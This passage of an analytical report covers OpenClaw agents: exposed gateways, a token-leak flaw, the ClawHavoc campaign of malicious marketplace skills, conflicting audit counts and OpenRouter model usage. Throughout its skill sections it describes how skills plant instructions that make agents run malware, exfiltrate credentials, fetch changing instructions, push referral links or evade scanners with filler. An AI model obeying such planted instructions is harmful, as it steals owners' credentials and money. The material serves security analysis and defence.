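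The trade press's claim has some support in the case of Docker. The Docker Compose file in version 2026.2.6-3 set the gateway to "LAN" mode, which binds it to 0.0.0.0. The setup script described in OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* does the same, so that a browser on the host can reach the gateway inside the container. OpenClaw changed the Podman launch script's default from LAN to loopback.

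OpenClaw has since begun to choose the address it listens on according to where it runs. By May 2026, it was extending its container detection to machines at the hosting company Fly. OpenClaw's documentation from July gives the default as loopback in most cases and 0.0.0.0 inside a detected container, except when certain features of Tailscale, a private-network service, are on. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the same rule.

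A gateway that listens on 0.0.0.0 inside a container is not necessarily reachable from the public internet. The standalone image publishes no port on the host, and whether outsiders can connect depends on the network around the container. But if an owner does publish a port, Docker can route connections around the ordinary rules of UFW, a common Linux firewall, so the owner may wrongly believe the firewall blocks the gateway.

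Outside containers, owners usually had to do something to expose the gateway. According to Cruz, the setup program offered local, LAN and Tailscale modes. Owners who chose LAN and opened the control page from another machine over an unencrypted connection got an error. Cruz most often saw two workarounds. Some owners turned on a setting that relaxed the page's identity check. Others put a reverse proxy, a web server that forwards visitors, on the same machine as the gateway. Every visitor then appeared local to the gateway, which could let anyone in without a password. According to the current documentation, the gateway rejects logins through a proxy on the same machine until the owner lists that proxy as trusted.

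The rules on passwords have also become stricter. By 12 January, OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026) described a block on listening beyond loopback without authentication. But until 26 January, the program checked only that the authentication mode was not "none". Since then it has checked that a token or password exists. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the "none" mode, according to the release notes Cruz quotes, though current documentation mentions it again.

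Setup now creates a token by default, even for a gateway that listens only locally. This default may explain much of the authentication in the published settings files. The gateway refuses to start with an empty token or one of the published placeholders, and OpenClaw's security audit command warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. A new browser on another machine also needs approval as a device, so a leaked token alone is less useful than it was in January.

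### Old versions and repairs

The page titles that help scanners find gateways also give a rough idea of how old the gateways' software is. In Hunt.io's data from 3 February, 68.9% of the titles were Clawdbot, 22.3% Moltbot and 8.8% OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's shares about a week later were 39.5%, 38.5% and 22.0%. The share with an older name had fallen from 91% to 78%, although the two scanners used different methods. Upgrades and new installations both reduce this share, so the fall doesn't show how many existing owners updated. Cruz found that the number of Moltbot instances was still rising after the project had become OpenClaw, and could not explain why people were installing an outdated version.

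Clawdbot was the oldest of the program's three names, and its large share meant that most owners of exposed instances had not yet moved to the repaired releases. Hunt.io mistook the names for competing versions and suggested that Clawdbot's share made it the most actively maintained.

One of the fixes they lacked was for a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that a malicious link could make the control page disclose the gateway's token, letting an attacker take over the agent. Techzine gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2026.1.29 as the fixed release. Gateways that listened only on loopback were also vulnerable, because the owner's own browser made the connection. So the flaw affected Mac minis behind home routers too, which no scan had counted.

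Estimates of how many exposed gateways remained vulnerable vary widely. Hunt.io counted every instance it found as vulnerable, but it identified them by title, and some could already have had the fix. It also described the flaw as an unprotected way to download stored keys, which does not match GitLab's advisory. SecurityScorecard found that 12,812 of its 40,214 instances (32%) were open to remote takeover. Its own blog gives 35.4%, and the third-party analysis lists another claim, 63%, as unverifiable. None of these estimates fits easily with the 78% of instances that had an older name, since most of those should have lacked the January fixes. The titles are probably the better guide for early February, but they can't show whether a gateway named OpenClaw has any later fixes.

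The security firm Trail of Bits has since audited the code in a programme run by OpenAI. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account from September, lists 24 confirmed flaws: two high-severity, 16 medium and six low. Some involved permissions that did not carry over correctly when one request led to several steps, or access that an owner had withdrawn while a long task was still running. OpenClaw fixed everything it considered actionable, in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support release 2026.7.33. All the dated counts above predate version 2026.8.1, so they don't show how many exposed gateways now have these fixes.

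## Audits of the skill marketplaces

Even if nobody outside can reach an agent's gateway, its owner may install a skill that contains harmful software. Security companies and university researchers have downloaded whole marketplaces, usually including ClawHub, to look for such skills. Their estimates of the share of bad skills range from under 1% to nearly half, mainly because they counted different things.

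### What a skill can do once installed

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, a text file with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. When a request seems to fit the description, the agent adds the instructions to the model's input. If the instructions include running a script from the folder, the script runs with the agent's permissions. By default, it runs on the host without an approval prompt.

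*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compares skills with ChatGPT Plugins, an add-on system that OpenAI closed in 2024. A plugin ran on its maker's server, could perform only the operations it had declared, and had to pass a review before publication. A skill's author doesn't have to declare what the skill needs, so neither the owner nor a scanner has a declaration to check its behaviour against. A single approval can also cover everything the skill does later. In December 2025, security researchers exploited this one-time approval to run live ransomware from a skill.

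A skill can be harmful without including any code, because its written instructions can tell the agent to open a password file or download a script from somewhere else. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces and found that only 13.6% contained scripts or other executable parts. Most consisted of instructions and documentation.

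An attacker can also spread an attack across several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill disguised as a troubleshooting tool. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a "diagnostic bundle", its settings file copies the owner's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle, and its script uploads the bundle to a remote server. A scanner that checks one file at a time may detect nothing unusual.

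Some skills fetch new instructions after installation, so even a careful check at installation can miss what they do later. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's skill directed agents to check for a new version every few hours and overwrite their copy. Whoever controlled Moltbook's website could therefore have sent new instructions to all its users' agents, 1.5 million according to the report.

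### The ClawHavoc campaign

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. *ASTELD*, by Li and colleagues, notes that the project did not require a code review. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, says attackers registered as developers and uploaded malicious skills in bulk.

The security company Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent called Alex to help audit the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and judged 341 of them malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used the same method to deliver a password-stealing program. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc.

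The attackers imitated skills that a new owner might look for. Some of the skills had names that misspelled "ClawHub", such as "cllawhub". Others offered cryptocurrency wallet trackers, trading bots for the betting site Polymarket, YouTube summaries, Google Workspace connections or automatic updates. The documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed another program that the skill needed first.

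On Windows, that program came in a password-protected archive and contained a trojan that recorded keystrokes. Attackers password-protect archives partly because malware scanners can't open them. On a Mac, the documentation gave a script to paste into the Terminal. That script fetched another, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

The thieves wanted keys to cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets, SSH credentials and browser passwords, according to a researcher quoted by The Hacker News. The Windows trojan could also take any credentials the agent already had. A few skills outside the main group worked differently. Two Polymarket tools hid a remote-control backdoor in working code, and a skill called "rankaj" sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

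It is less clear who usually ran the malicious command. The Hacker News describes users pasting it into the Terminal themselves, while Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes text that told the agent to run it. The difference matters because an allowlist or a sandbox without a network connection could stop the agent from downloading the program, but OpenClaw can't stop an owner who pastes the command into their own Terminal. Removing the skill afterwards was not always enough, because some of the fake updaters also created a scheduled job that kept the connection to the attackers open.

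### Conflicting counts of malicious skills

Koi published a second count on 16 February. By then ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. The new finds included fake security scanners. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender reported in early February that about 17% of the skills it had analysed were malicious.

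The highest count is 1,184. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, which draws on Antiy's work, reports that researchers had traced that many packages to 12 accounts by 5 February. Li and colleagues' *ASTELD* presents 1,184 as a later total, reached as the investigation widened. But 5 February is eleven days before Koi counted 824, so the three numbers can't be successive counts of the same thing.

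The counts probably use different units. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted every skill ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, 3,984 in total, and treated all versions of a skill as one. If the 1,184 malicious skills were counted the same way, they would make up nearly 30% of everything published by then, more than twice the share for which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own scanner raised a critical alarm. The 1,184 figure is more plausible if it counts each new version and repeat upload as a separate package, although this explanation rests only on the totals.

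Repeat uploads were common. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. A count of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on how often a few attackers uploaded the same skill.

Sources also give two figures for the largest single publisher. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious AI Agent Plugins Were Hiding in Plain Sight on ClawHub* (2026) attributes 314 skills to one account, and VPN Central attributes 677. The 314 belongs with the total of 341 and the 677 with the total of 1,184, so neither figure can be used with the other's total. They may describe the same account, counted once by skill and once by package, or two different accounts.

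In both versions, one publisher accounts for most of the campaign, with 92% of the smaller total or 57% of the larger. If all 314 of that publisher's skills were among Koi's 341, excluding them would reduce the malicious share of ClawHub from 11.9% to 1.1% (27 of 2,543). The early percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely an ordinary publisher was to be an attacker.

### Malicious, flawed and flagged skills

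A skill is malicious if its author meant it to do harm. An honest author can publish a flawed skill, for example by leaving a password in the code or by having the agent read web pages that strangers can edit. A scanner may flag either kind, along with harmless skills that resemble them.

The Snyk report gives separate numbers for these. Its scanner combined fixed rules with language models that judged each skill, and it found critical issues in 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%). These were signs of prompt injection, malicious code or suspicious downloads. The report also lists 1,467 skills (36.8%) with issues at other levels of severity. The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious. This is a minimum, because they did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged.

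Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular skills from another marketplace, skills.sh. The detection rate doesn't account for malicious skills that every detector missed, because the confirmed skills came from those the scanner had already flagged.

Later papers have also mixed up the categories when repeating the numbers. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk for "1,467 malicious payloads" in ClawHub, but Snyk's number was for skills with security issues, many of them honest mistakes. The error raises the malicious share from 1.9% to 36.8%.

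*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) collected 26,502 ClawHub skills up to 18 March and relied on the marketplace's own safety labels, which marked more than 30% as suspicious or malicious. Only about 600 of the more than 9,000 suspicious skills had a label for a specific risk. Many of the publishers with the most risky skills were companies or organisations with no apparent intention to cause harm. Their skills ran code or contacted outside services, which people often want skills to do.

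The labels also depended on which tool assigned them. A language model rated as benign about 20% of the skills that VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, had flagged. Hu and colleagues tried to predict the labels from what a publisher submits, and their best program was right 72.6% of the time on a test set, compared with 50% for guessing. That score measures only how often the program agreed with ClawHub's scanners.

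A high flag rate is compatible with a low rate of malice. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best existing scanner, from the technology company Cisco, caught 96% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 23% of harmless ones. Suppose that 100 skills in a marketplace of 10,000 are malicious. The scanner would flag 96 of those and about 2,277 of the 9,900 harmless ones:

96 / (96 + 2,277) ≈ 4%

It would flag nearly a quarter of the marketplace, and only one flagged skill in 25 would be malicious.

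Wang and colleagues designed a scanner, MalSkills, to reduce these false alarms. It first lists the sensitive operations in a skill's code and text, such as reading a credentials file or contacting a server. It then traces whether data passes from one operation to another, even across files, and asks a language model to interpret the result. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, it caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones.

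They then ran the scanner on 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged 620, and two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the total. On ClawHub, the scanner flagged 252 of 37,858 skills, and the reviewers confirmed 230 of those (91%). They confirmed only 46% of the flagged skills from the other six marketplaces. About nine in ten of the 400 malicious skills stole data.

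The 0.27% is probably too low, because MalSkills tended to miss skills that used documentation to persuade people to download something, which was ClawHavoc's main method. But some of the 230 may already have been unavailable, because the ClawHub sample came partly from the marketplace's archive. The platforms had not yet confirmed the reports when the paper appeared.

Such audits are difficult to repeat. An earlier study had confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Wang and colleagues wanted to reuse the 157 but could retrieve only 57. They ran the earlier study's published scanner on those 57, and it detected six.

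Cao and colleagues examined marketplaces' own ratings of software-engineering skills. In ClawHub's June data, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, both marked the same 19.6% of these skills as suspicious. VirusTotal alone marked another 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone another 17.3%, so nearly half of the skills (48.3%) had at least one warning.

Warnings from VirusTotal and SkillSpector coincided on 19.6% of skills, compared with the roughly 11% expected by chance, but each scanner still found much that the other didn't. The warnings that only VirusTotal gave mostly concerned shell commands and remote scripts, while those that only SkillSpector gave more often concerned vague instructions or excessive access.

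SkillNet's ratings are much more favourable, with the safety of 81.9% of its software-engineering skills rated good and none rated poor. SkillsMP published no ratings. The marketplaces have mostly different skills, but safety labels evidently also depend a good deal on who assigns them.

| Audit of ClawHub, 2026 | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, spring | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 0.6% |
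| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Judged malicious | 7.7% |
| Koi, first audit | Judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | Critical issue, by scanner | 13.4% |
| Cao and colleagues, June | Flagged by both scanners (software engineering only) | 19.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, 18 March | Labelled suspicious or malicious | over 30% |
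| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | Issue at another level of severity | 36.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, June | Flagged by at least one scanner (software engineering only) | 48.3% |

The rows on malicious skills are the relevant ones for an owner who wants to know whether someone wrote a skill to steal from them. The lower rows are more useful for judging how much access skills request and how carefully people write them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) cites an older study that found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, a figure that also belongs with the flaws in the lower rows.

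### ClawHub's screening and what passed it

ClawHub first responded to the campaign by adding a report button. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and the marketplace automatically hid any skill that more than three people reported. This system relied on users noticing the problem after they had found the skill. Someone with four accounts could also probably hide a competitor's harmless skill.

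After the findings in February, ClawHub added automatic checks by VirusTotal and by its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills that they classed as malicious. A language model also rates whether a skill's instructions, installation method and requested credentials fit its stated purpose. In June, it rated the scope of the instructions fully acceptable in only 23% of software-engineering skills and raised a concern about it in 24%. ClawHub announced a partnership with Nvidia on 1 June, and Nvidia's scanner now checks all skills.

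*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) states that ClawHavoc got through despite official vetting tools. However, Unit 42 dates the VirusTotal and ClawScan checks to after the February disclosures. The original campaign is therefore better evidence of what happens without screening, and the checks should be judged by the skills that researchers found later.

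Wang and colleagues' 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills are part of that evidence. They came from ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, all of which claimed to have security checks. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and describes five harmful skills that remained available:

- Two skills for users of TradingView, a financial charts site, appeared on 17 May and led to a password stealer for Macs. They repeated the ClawHavoc prerequisite trick almost unchanged, with a new server and a different stealer. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other.
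- A skill called omnicogg put its malicious command at the start of a README file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, and VirusTotal still rated it clean.
- money-radar offered advice on financial products. Before each answer, it made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and told it always to use the referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time.
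- letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy at the lowest price before giving the agents any, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

The last two made money for their publishers without installing malware, so a malware scanner had little to detect. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases prove that harmful skills could pass the screening, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because Unit 42 does not say what share they were of the skills it checked.

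Hossain and colleagues found that the scanners they compared missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose threat lay in natural-language instructions or in how several parts worked together. However, they define "malicious" more broadly than usual. They count a skill as malicious if the log of a sandbox run shows harmful behaviour, and some of their runs used prompts designed to provoke it. In one example, an agent with a skill for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu scheduled ten jobs, each to run every minute, within 29 seconds of such prompts. That behaviour could result from an author's carelessness as easily as from criminal intent.

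Nvidia's scanner looks for the excessive access and hidden instructions that VirusTotal often misses, and it might have flagged some of the five. But it marks 36.9% of software-engineering skills as suspicious, so many owners will probably learn to ignore its warnings. ClawHub's checks don't cover skills installed from elsewhere, and Snyk found four malicious ones in a single GitHub repository. Hermes Agent scans skills at installation, which gives its users some protection against these.

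Many of these audits come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Snyk recommends its own scanner, and Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product for monitoring agents. The audits' totals depend more on judgement than their individual examples, which are easy to check. The academic studies that confirmed skills by hand found lower shares.

### Downloads, installations and infections

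The audits count every skill on offer equally, so a skill with no downloads affects every percentage above as much as the most popular one on ClawHub. A skill can do damage only if an owner finds and installs it, and the owner or the agent then carries out its harmful instruction.

Download counts narrow this down only a little. Hu and colleagues found that most skills had between 30 and 60 downloads and that fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. ClawHub recorded just over 150,000 installations in its first three months, or about six per skill in Hu and colleagues' data. Most downloads evidently did not lead to an installation. Some downloads must have come from researchers and scanners, since anyone auditing a whole marketplace downloads thousands of skills they don't intend to use.

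Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a skill look popular. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that popularity therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and report that many malicious skills had significant download counts before ClawHub removed them. VPN Central reports thousands of downloads for ClawHavoc skills that stayed online after the first removals, but it is unknown how many were by real people.

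The installation total also suggests that the typical owner uses few skills from ClawHub. The 150,000 installations come to fewer than four for each of the roughly 40,000 active instances in OpenClaw's April telemetry. This is only a rough guide, because the dates don't match and the telemetry misses some agents.

The evidence of actual installations is better for a campaign from July 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) reports that the campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and the tokens that programmers use to publish software. The affected machines included developers' computers and the automated systems that build and test their code. These systems may reinstall the same skill for every job, so the number of people affected could be far smaller than the number of installations. The paper's description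 does not identify the marketplace, and the skill format works with dozens of agent programs, so the figure cannot be attributed to OpenClaw.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that nearly 1,200 skills in the ClawHavoc campaign stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials "at scale". The number of victims could be much higher or lower than the number of skills. Unit 42 found the campaign's original server still in use more than three months after its exposure, with new skills connecting to it. The attackers have probably had some success, since they have kept the server running that long and may be paying up to $1,000 a month for the malware.

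## Token records of the models behind the agents

A hidden instruction in a skill or an e-mail does harm only if the backend model follows it, and models differ in how readily they do so. Internet scans don't show which model a gateway calls. The best public evidence of this comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives programs access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes how many tokens each program uses.

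### How one agent comes to use several models

If the primary model is unavailable, OpenClaw tries the fallbacks in the order the owner listed them. It tests the primary again from time to time and switches back once the primary responds.

The owner can also change models from a chat with the command /model. According to OpenClaw, this changes only that chat by default, so a family group can run on a cheap model while the owner's main chat uses an expensive one. An extra flag changes the default for one agent or the whole installation. Scheduled jobs that follow the default then use the new model from their next run, which the owner may not have intended. OpenClaw accepts any model unless the owner lists the permitted ones.

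OpenClaw automatically sends some jobs to other models. If the main model can't read images, OpenClaw calls the image model named in the settings file, and PDF files can have their own model. A small "utility" model writes chat titles. By default, this is Claude Haiku 4.5 for owners who choose Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna for owners who choose an OpenAI model. To title a chat on the control page, OpenClaw sends the utility model up to the first 1,000 characters of the owner's first message, so an owner who picks a utility model from another company also sends that company part of the conversation.

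OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* also describes an "openrouter/auto" option, which lets OpenRouter pick a model for each request. A single task can take many requests, so different models could handle its successive steps.

All of these models can work from the same workspace files. Suppose Anthropic's service fails overnight and MiniMax's model runs the 3 a.m. heartbeat instead. It reads an e-mail claiming that the landlord has a new bank account and saves the account number in MEMORY.md. When Claude resumes in the morning, its input includes the note but not the e-mail, which Claude might have treated as suspicious. The note may not record which model wrote it.

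### One month of OpenClaw's traffic

On 4 December 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page listed 10.5 trillion "total tokens" and 504 models used. OpenRouter counts both the text sent to a model and the text it returns. The total appears to cover the same month as the page's list of models, so dividing a model's tokens by the total gives a usable share. Although the label suggests a total since January, when OpenClaw first appeared on the platform, a running total can't fall, and this one was 6.95 trillion in the copy of 23 May, 4.65 trillion in the copy of 2 September and 13.6 trillion in the copy of 15 November. The May and September copies also carry the label "Last 30 days".

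The number of models rose from 390 in May to 414, 500 and then 504, even while the token total was falling. The count may well include every model that any OpenClaw owner has tried since January.

The prices below are the ones OpenRouter listed on 5 November, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Tokens, month to 4 December | Share of total | Input / output price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
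| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 3.03 trillion | 28.9% | 1.00 / 2.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 1.54 trillion | 14.7% | 0.006 / 0.50 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 1.41 trillion | 13.4% | 0.11 / 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 965 billion | 9.2% | 0.006 / 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 523 billion | 5.0% | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 347 billion | 3.3% | free |
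| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 216 billion | 2.1% | 0.06 / 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | 187 billion | 1.8% | 0.04 / 0.45 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 164 billion | 1.6% | 0.07 / 1.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 125 billion | 1.2% | 0.10 / 0.50 |

The top ten models account for 81% of the total, and the eight Chinese models among them account for 77%. OpenRouter lists versions of a model separately, which makes the top two developers look further apart than they are. DeepSeek's four entries add up to 2.91 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Step 5 Preview.

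GPT-6 Luna is the only top-ten model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All models below tenth place together accounted for about 2 trillion tokens. Even if all of those tokens had gone to these three companies, their combined share would have been 20%, and the longer list from early November suggests that the actual share was much lower.

### Open weights, free access and anonymous models

Most of these models are open-weight. StepFun, a company in Shanghai, published the weights of Step 5 Preview on 15 October, according to IT之家's *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 大模型权重开放，支持 100 万 token 上下文窗口*. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). OpenRouter describes MiniMax M3.1 Flash as open-weight and Nemotron 3 Ultra as open. DeepSeek has generally published its models' weights too, although OpenRouter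 doesn't mention them in its description of V4.1 Flash.

OpenRouter passes requests to copies of the models on providers' servers, so the owners in this record were not running them at home. Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters. The smaller of its two published versions stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up about 600 gigabytes of memory, far more than a Mac mini has. StepFun released its successor, Step 5, at the start of December without public weights but has promised them for later, according to *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026). If OpenClaw's owners switch to Step 5, their most-used model may be a closed one for a while.

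Free access partly explains some of the rankings. Step 3.5 Flash led in March, and OpenRouter had offered a free version since January, which StepFun's *Pricing Details* advertised. Step 5 Preview was not free when it led in November, and its input and output prices were the highest of the ten in the table.

On 6 May, OpenRouter marked three of its top twenty models as free, and they had 17% of the group's tokens. On 5 November it marked two, with 3%. These shares are approximate because OpenRouter apparently adds up the tokens of all versions of a model but shows the price of only one, so some tokens of a "free" model may have cost money. For example, MiniMax M3 had an ordinary listing on 5 November, but the next day OpenRouter labelled it "batch" (a cheaper service for work that can wait), though its token count was almost the same.

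Some owners did not know whose model they were using. Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a false name before they release it. One such model, Elephant Alpha, handled 239 billion OpenClaw tokens in the month to 6 May. It carried a warning that its provider might log prompts and use them to improve the model, and those prompts include the owner's e-mail if the agent reads it. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3-Flash as "Ox Alpha" for six days in August, and it processed about 23 trillion tokens in that time. Most of those came from programs other than OpenClaw, since OpenClaw's total for the 30 days to 2 September was 4.65 trillion.

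### Changes from March to December

etnet's *【ＡＩ】階躍星辰Step 3.5 Flash全面開源，衝上OpenClaw榜首* (2026) has the first dated ranking, from 5 March. If that ranking covered a month, as the later ones did, most of the use it counted took place in February. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fifth. City News Service's *Shanghai AI Models Surge in Global Popularity* (2026) gives the top three from a week later.

| Date in 2026 | 30-day total | Leading models |
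| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 March | not given | Step 3.5 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, Trinity Large Preview |
| 13 March | not given | Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 |
| 6 May | not given | GLM 5 Turbo (885 billion), MiniMax M2.7 (859 billion), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (827 billion) |
| 23 May | 6.95 trillion | not given |
| 2 September | 4.65 trillion | not given |
| 15 November | 13.6 trillion | Step 5 Preview (6.29 trillion), MiniMax M3.1 Flash (1.23 trillion), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (1.18 trillion) |
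| 4 December | 10.5 trillion | Step 5 Preview (3.03 trillion), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (1.54 trillion), MiniMax M3.1 Flash (1.41 trillion) |

None of May's leading models was in the top three in November, so a safety test of today's leading model can be out of date within months. Tokens were also spread much more evenly in May, when the leader, GLM 5 Turbo, had 11% of the top twenty models' total. In early November, Step 5 Preview's share was about half.

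OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 37% of the top twenty's tokens on 6 May and 4% on 5 November. Part of that fall is due to the volume of Step 5 Preview, but without that model their November share would still have been 8%. Their combined token count also fell, from 2.94 trillion to 0.45 trillion.

Other programs on OpenRouter also shifted toward Chinese models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), an investor report updated in June, estimates that the share of the platform's use going to models from Chinese open-source labs grew from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than half.

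Between 15 November and 4 December, OpenClaw's total fell by 3.1 trillion tokens and Step 5 Preview's by 3.3 trillion. Use of all the other models together hardly changed. The fall came almost entirely from people running Step 5 Preview, and they don't seem to have moved to another model on OpenRouter. A few very heavy users or the end of a promotion could explain this pattern.

### Price and Anthropic's subscription rules

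Until April, many owners ran OpenClaw on Claude for a flat monthly fee by signing in with their Claude account, and the agent's use counted against the plan's allowance. Anthropic ended this for Pro and Max subscribers on 4 April 2026. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quotes Anthropic's e-mail telling subscribers that outside harnesses would now draw on "extra usage". Owners could still use Claude in OpenClaw, but they had to pay for what the agent used. The Next Web (2026) reports that costs rose by up to 50 times for some. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* adds that Anthropic's terms already required developers to get its approval before offering Claude logins in their own products.

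Anthropic then announced a second change for 15 June. According to Zed, which makes a code editor, each plan would get a separate monthly credit for outside programs, from $20 for Pro to $200 for the largest Max plan. Once the credit ran out, owners who had enabled extra usage would pay the standard rate per token.

The credit would not go far with an always-on agent. At the hourly default for Anthropic accounts before version 2.0, heartbeats with the full history came to about 2.4 million tokens a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens in May:

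2.4 × $3 = $7.20 a day

At that rate, heartbeats alone use up $20 in less than three days. Discounts for text the provider has already processed would make the money last longer. On MiniMax M2.7, at $0.30 per million tokens, the same heartbeats cost 72 cents a day.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fifth place on OpenRouter in early March to third in May, as one would expect if some subscribers had started paying by the token there. By November, the combined use of Anthropic's models in the top twenty had fallen from 1.81 trillion tokens to 0.23 trillion. Price is the most likely reason, but some owners may have switched to an account with Anthropic, where OpenRouter wouldn't record their use.

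Price explains much less of the order among the cheaper models. GLM 5 Turbo, which OpenRouter described as designed for agents like OpenClaw, led in May at $1.20 per million input tokens, four times the price of MiniMax M2.7 in second place. Step 5 Preview led in November at more than 100 times the listed input price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Owners seem to avoid the most expensive models more than they look for the cheapest.

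In the month to 6 May, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth by tokens but first by estimated spending, with all tokens counted at input prices. The 560 billion tokens that owners sent through Opus would have cost $2.8 million, while the 885 billion on GLM 5 Turbo would have cost $1.1 million. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* reports a similar gap across 30 programs in April, with Anthropic at 17% of tokens and about 62% of estimated spending.

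### Hermes Agent and ZeroClaw

Nous Research also lets users of Hermes Agent switch models by command, through a fallback or for a particular channel. Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw in daily tokens on 10 May, according to Robo Rhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026). By 18 November, OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* listed a total of 56.8 trillion tokens, about four times OpenClaw's. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* notes that some people complain that Hermes Agent needs more tokens for the same work, so the higher total doesn't imply four times as many users.

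The two programs' users had access to the same models on OpenRouter but chose differently. In mid-November, Step 5 Preview had 46% of OpenClaw's tokens and 5% of Hermes Agent's. Hermes Agent's users relied most on DeepSeek, whose three models in the top ten had 41% of the tokens. GPT-6 Luna was eighth on Hermes Agent's list with 1.75 trillion tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 was tenth with 1.32 trillion. Opus 5.5 had roughly 0.11 trillion on OpenClaw's list earlier that month. The two lists should be much more alike if users chose on price alone. Setup guides, default suggestions or a few very large users could explain the difference.

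CodeSOTA's *ZeroClaw* (2026) gives a breakdown of ZeroClaw's tokens by model from 14 April. It lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at 87.9%, which can't be right, because the percentages are based on a total of 4.2 billion tokens and the twenty models listed add up to 22.8 billion. Out of 22.8 billion, Nemotron's share is 16%, followed by Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model, at 12% and MiniMax M2.7 at 10%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 23%, compared with 37% in OpenClaw's list three weeks later. ZeroClaw's traffic was so small that a handful of owners could have changed these numbers.

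### What OpenRouter's record misses

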